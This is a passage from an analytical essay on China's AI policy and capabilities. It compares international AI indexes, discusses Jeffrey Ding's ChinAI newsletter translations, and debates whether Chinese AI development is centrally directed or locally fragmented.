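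In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) found a much smaller difference, scoring the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4. They scored each indicator against fixed upper and lower limits, not as a share of a world total, so both countries' scores can rise at once. Comparing the two indexes therefore doesn't show that China moved from half of America's capabilities to almost 90 per cent. Of the 8.7-point gap, 3.6 points come from policy and governance, which Li and Yin measured partly by counting national and provincial policy documents. Zeng's work on overlapping provincial plans suggests that a large number of documents is a poor sign of strength.

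China led only in social impact, by 7.0 to 4.1. Li and Yin cited the wide use of mobile payments and China's 51.1 per cent share of new industrial robots in 2023. This seems to conflict with Ding's later argument, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, that China is slow to spread new technology through its economy.

They also scored seven regions of China. The east, which includes Shanghai, scored 40.0, the north 35.9 and the south 28.4, while the other four all scored below 11. These scores show how concentrated Chinese AI is, but not whether the central government or the regions caused that concentration. The regional scores are hard to compare with the national one. East China scored higher than China as a whole on technical performance, 71.7 against about 67, but only about half as high on research.

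Chinese researchers have also found China behind the United States. In July 2026, an institute under MoST published an index of 46 countries that gave the United States 78.44 and China 60.49 (Liu, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). The gap narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. The institute included the stock of AI computing power, the measure missing from Ding's index, and found that China still trailed on it.

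Stanford also publishes an annual report without a single overall score. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the gap in model performance has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

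The same report found much larger differences in resources. The United States had 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Stanford HAI warned that private investment probably understates Chinese spending because it leaves out government guidance funds. In *美國 AI 投資逾 2859 億美元遙遙領先 中國模型表現差距卻不到 3%*, Fang (2026) cited an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if all of that money had arrived in the last ten of those years, it would average about $18 billion a year. With that added to China's private investment in 2025, the American figure would still be about nine times as large.

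## The ChinAI newsletter and the debate since 2018

Ding started the ChinAI newsletter in the year his report came out. He explained on a McKinsey Global Institute podcast that an issue usually contains his English translation of one Chinese article, white paper or blog post about AI, with his commentary and some reading recommendations. He had reached issue 353 by April 2026, when he marked the newsletter's eighth year. That is about 44 issues a year, which fits his description of the schedule as "(sometimes) weekly". The newsletter is free to read, though some readers choose to pay.

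In the description of the audio edition, Ding writes that on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves". He thought English-speaking readers were missing most of what these people wrote. In a 2019 article for the news site TechNode, he observed that Chinese outlets translated and analysed important Western reports and research within a day or two, but that few people translated in the other direction.

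He thought this was partly why people abroad had an exaggerated view of Chinese AI. While headlines described Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley, the investor Li Guofei, who had interviewed Tencent insiders, wrote in Chinese that the company's departments treated customer data as their "private property". The department that ran advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had no access to the WeChat team's data. Li's essay suggests that the kind of rivalry Ding had described between ministries also existed within Tencent.

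### Four translations

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a powerful AI model in January 2025, and Chinese officials rushed to adopt it. A Chinese think tank reported that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" it by early March. In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* (2025), Ding translated an investigation of what these governments had bought, by Erica Zhao of Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site. Most had bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. Zhao asked the vendors about repeat sales, and only one leading vendor had made any, selling two machines to a single research institute. Enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten.

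Ding concluded that the early buyers, mainly state-owned enterprises and local governments, wanted to boast that they had adopted DeepSeek. This supports the fragmented reading, because officials were serving their own reputations. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, local agencies began using DeepSeek before the central government had announced whether it would do so. But dozens of governments made the same choice within about two months, because they knew without an order what would look good in Beijing.

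An article from that August fits the top-down reading better. The State Council had just issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through six areas, from science and industry to public administration. *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), from the technology outlet Synced, which Ding translated in full, called the policy "top-level design" and described it as more targeted and systematic than the 2017 plan. It predicted that China would be "fully AI-ized" within ten years. The article is good evidence that people in the industry took the policy as a serious signal, but it came out only a day after the policy, too early to show whether anyone would carry it out. It also listed "fragmented applications" among the problems the State Council was trying to fix.

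In early 2026 Ding translated Yilun Liu's review of the computing industry in 2025, published by Leiphone. Liu wrote that the fashion for all-in-one machines had lasted about four months. He also described companies that rented out computing power mainly to raise their share price. Several would split a project, so that one might do 20 per cent of the work and still report all of the revenue. In the same issue, *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding recommended a paper by Ran Guo on a policy that had let companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets since January 2024. Only 199 listed companies, 2 per cent of the total, reported any data assets that year, worth $309 million in all. Local state-owned firms and local governments' financing companies were the keenest to take part. The big internet companies, which make the most effective use of data, held back because of red tape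 and regulatory risk. Guo's paper is better evidence for the fragmented reading than the DeepSeek story, because it follows one central policy through several kinds of organisation and finds that each responded according to its own interests.

The fourth translation concerns the military. Chinese companies have long wanted to copy Palantir, an American data analysis firm that sends its engineers to work at its clients' sites. In *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026), Ding translated another Leiphone essay on why none has succeeded. Chinese businesses will not sign large contracts for what is mostly consulting. Menglin Li, a vice-president at one of the imitators, MiningLamp, also called it "almost unimaginable in China" for a company to embed its staff in the armed forces as Palantir does. Ding took this as a warning against assuming that China's Military-Civil Fusion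 strategy has joined private companies and the army seamlessly. Li had an obvious reason to blame conditions in China for his company's position. The essay also names several Chinese firms that specialise in defence, so the army may have close private suppliers that work in some other way.

### How Ding chooses what to translate

Ding told the McKinsey podcast that he translated pieces he had "really enjoyed reading that week". In some issues, such as *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, he previews ten recent articles from his usual sources, and readers vote for the one he will translate next. Paying readers' votes count for more. The ten articles in that issue, from the summer of 2026, came from a wide range of sources, including a think tank under MIIT and a journal of political thought.

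Even so, Leiphone supplied three of the four translations described here. Its reporters talk to sales staff and managers, who know much more about machines that customers don't reorder than about the leadership's decisions. Ding and his readers may also prefer articles that contradict a common Western belief, since those are the most interesting to read in English. Chinese censorship also limits what anyone can publish about the leadership. All of this would make China look more fragmented in ChinAI than it is.

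The newsletter is therefore more reliable for disproving sweeping claims than for establishing general ones. Zhao's reporting shows that "fully deployed" often meant very little, but it cannot show how Chinese organisations use AI on average, or how often a central policy succeeds without attracting a critical article.

### From who directs AI to how widely it spreads

In his academic work, Ding turned to why past industrial revolutions made some countries richer and more powerful than others, the subject of his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He applied the book's argument to China that November in "China's AI Implementation Gap". He distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through an economy.

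Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for a long time, have uses in many industries, and depend on further innovations in those industries. Electricity, for example, raised productivity a great deal only once factory owners had reorganised their plants to use it. In Ding's account, America overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 because its manufacturers adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry, not because it dominated the new electrical and chemical industries.

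He argued that China was much weaker at diffusion than at innovation:

- It ranked 83rd in the world on a United Nations index of access to information and communications technology, 67 places behind the United States.
- American companies' rate of cloud computing adoption was over 85 per cent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate.
- Fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized enterprises had begun using data-based prediction in their business by 2020.
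- China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States.

The cloud and small-business figures were several years old by 2024 and covered older technologies that Ding expected AI to depend on. He had less direct evidence on large AI models. He quoted a Leiphone report that many Chinese companies "do not really use large models", but he cited a survey in which only 7 per cent of Americans used ChatGPT every day, and he acknowledged that the gap was not unique to China.

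Researchers who have since studied adoption disagree. MERICS described local adoption of large language models as high, though hardware problems were holding back wider use. Matt Sheehan, who had called the 2017 plan a wish list, rejected Ding's general thesis in a September 2025 post, *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*. He thought China had spread technology very well for about 20 years, from factory upgrades to mobile internet services.

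Whoever is right, this is a separate claim from the one Ding made in 2018. A country could spread AI quickly with or without central direction. Ding's examples of successful diffusion in China include high-speed rail, which the state built, and mobile payments, which private companies developed. Slow adoption also does not show that Beijing lacks control, because Ding blamed some of it on the central government's rules, such as censorship and requirements to store data inside China, which made cloud services harder for small businesses to use.

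### Local competition and the positions in between

Local governments have continued to compete for AI companies, now often by subsidising their computing power. Shanghai offered RMB 600 million in vouchers that cover up to 30 per cent of the cost of renting computing power, RMB 300 million for companies that use other firms' language models, and RMB 100 million for training data (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025). Elsewhere, a single organisation can receive between RMB 1 million and 10 million a year, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

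Some cities offer vouchers because their neighbours do. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), which retells a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta that had few AI companies and little need for computing power. Pressure from nearby cities led it to introduce vouchers anyway, and companies redeemed few of them. The city's officials feared losing out on an industry, and no ministry appears to have told them to act.

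A central programme can set off the same behaviour. Under "Eastern Data, Western Computing", Beijing encouraged data centre construction in western provinces, where electricity is cheap. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in an Australian security think tank's The Strategist, reports that this led to competition between governments, speculative building and many idle centres. Ding had covered empty computing centres in ChinAI as early as January 2024, in *China's idle AI computing centers*.

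Several authors place themselves between the two readings. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) describe a "subtle and collaborative approach" in which central and local governments work with private companies, acting as investors, regulators and buyers, rather than a comprehensive top-down system that leaves little room for anyone else to act. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* gives the example of Hangzhou, whose leading technology companies, including DeepSeek, benefited from decades of support from the province, the city and its districts. This support also brought more Party control. Since 2019 the province has used "chain leaders", senior officials who coordinate whole supply chains with the heads of industry associations.

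Sheehan's own middle position is the most useful, because he explains how central signals and local interests fit together. He calls national technology plans "call-and-response". The leadership announces that a technology matters, officials respond for the career reasons he described in 2018, and companies and investors follow, hoping to profit. Ding had described a similar pattern in his Nesta essay, writing that the 2017 plan had a "lead geese effect" and prompted more than 20 provinces to issue at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018.

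Sheehan adds that the response needs money. He believes the 2017 plan did speed up the industry, because local governments had cash to spend and investors expected to profit from following the state. Local finances were much worse by 2025. Government revenue had fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent, mainly because of lower income from land sales. He therefore doubted that AI Plus would have the same effect, although he thought richer places such as Shanghai and Shenzhen might still manage it. If he is right, the leadership's influence over AI depends heavily on local governments' finances.

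### The case for central direction

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and SCSP, states the top-down reading most forcefully. Strider sells intelligence on foreign state activity, and SCSP is a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. They call China's construction of AI data centres "not a market trend" but a "state-driven, globally networked campaign", and they want America to respond with a national strategy. As evidence they cite China's goal of devoting 35 per cent of a planned 300 exaflops of computing capacity to AI by 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The target shows the central government's ambition, but competing cities and companies could also have built the capacity.

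The United States Studies Centre in Sydney gives a more general reason to expect central direction to work. China's leaders do not face elections, so they can set policy many years ahead and steer investment towards it. Ding made much the same point in 2018.

Chips are the best example. Beijing made domestic production a top priority after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. MERICS describes Huawei leading the effort and working closely with domestic chip makers, while developers of AI models and applications get less direct state support. This is an important qualification to the view that China's AI effort is fragmented. When a goal matters for national security and only a few companies can achieve it, the central government can organise them much more tightly than hundreds of cities looking for AI startups.

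Centralisation has also increased across industrial policy, according to RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers see drawbacks as well as benefits for Beijing, because tighter control could discourage the local experiments that produced much of China's earlier growth. They also found that subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases had levelled off or declined since about 2022 as local budgets tightened. Lower local spending could therefore reflect a lack of money rather than obedience to Beijing.

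### Beijing's power since 2020

In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba RMB 18.2 billion the following April, and the campaign against technology companies continued into 2022. These actions made clear that China's large private companies could not ignore the state. The CAC used similar power over AI. By Sheehan's account, it blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023, then made companies wait months for permission.

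Officials found it harder to revive the industry. The Party began publicly courting private companies again in mid-2023, but investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, according to figures Sheehan took from the IT Juzi database. He thinks erratic policy had destroyed investors' trust. Covid lockdowns, a weak economy and the departure of American funds also contributed, and investment peaked midway through the crackdown, so the crackdown cannot explain the whole decline. Still, the episode suggests that Beijing is much better at stopping private activity than at starting it.

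The leadership has also shown that it can settle disputes among the ministries. In March 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that ranks above them. MoST took on the commission's administrative work but lost several of its own responsibilities, including planning for high-tech industry, which went to MIIT. The NDRC has since become the main coordinator of AI policy. Sheehan reports that it wrote AI Plus and had spent two years keeping the other ministries in line. Ding's picture of ministries fighting for control of AI was plausible for 2017 and 2018, but it fits 2025 much less well.

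In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that officials proposing new projects always named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and he asked whether every province really had to develop them. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the fragmented reading, because Xi has the most authority over the system. It also undermines the idea that overlapping local plans were simply what the leadership wanted. But officials had chosen these industries because Beijing kept telling them they were important, and Beijing soon repeated that message.

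AI Plus, which the State Council issued a month later, calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Sheehan asked several people, some with a background in Chinese law or policy, whether these rates applied to the six priority areas or to the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most thought the text was unclear. He concluded that such targets are "more gestural than actual". Beijing can hardly hold officials to targets that nobody can measure, so AI Plus lets it signal a priority but gives it little means of checking whether officials follow through.

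The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes how the Party's recommendations for the plan made AI Plus central to national modernisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the previous plan referred to building data centres, whereas the new one refers to "computing power" and ties it to the electricity system. Planning computing power and electricity together needs more central coordination than approving separate buildings. The provinces still made similar choices, with 27 of them naming high-quality datasets as a foundation for AI development in the same period.

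By July 2026 Beijing was "clamping down hard" on the subsidies and tax breaks that local governments used to attract companies, according to the consultancy Trivium China (2026). Local governments still had the same reasons to compete, and they began to offer cheap renewable electricity, places to test new products and guaranteed buyers instead.

### Official output and the 2017 targets

On paper, the 2017 plan has been very successful. MIIT estimated in January 2026 that China's core AI industry had passed RMB 1.2 trillion in 2025, triple the plan's target for that year (400 billion) and already above its target for 2030 (1 trillion).

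The growth this implies is hard to believe. One estimate that Zeng cites put the core industry at RMB 57 billion in 2019. To reach RMB 1.2 trillion six years later, it would have needed to grow by about 66 per cent a year, through the crackdown, the lockdowns and a steep fall in private investment. The two figures almost certainly cover different things. The core industry never had a clear boundary, and gross output counts some components twice.

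Some of the growth must be real, since large language models and the computing centres that run them barely existed as a business in 2019. But statisticians could also have raised the total by counting more chips, servers and cloud services as AI, and the headline figure does not show how much of the growth came from each.
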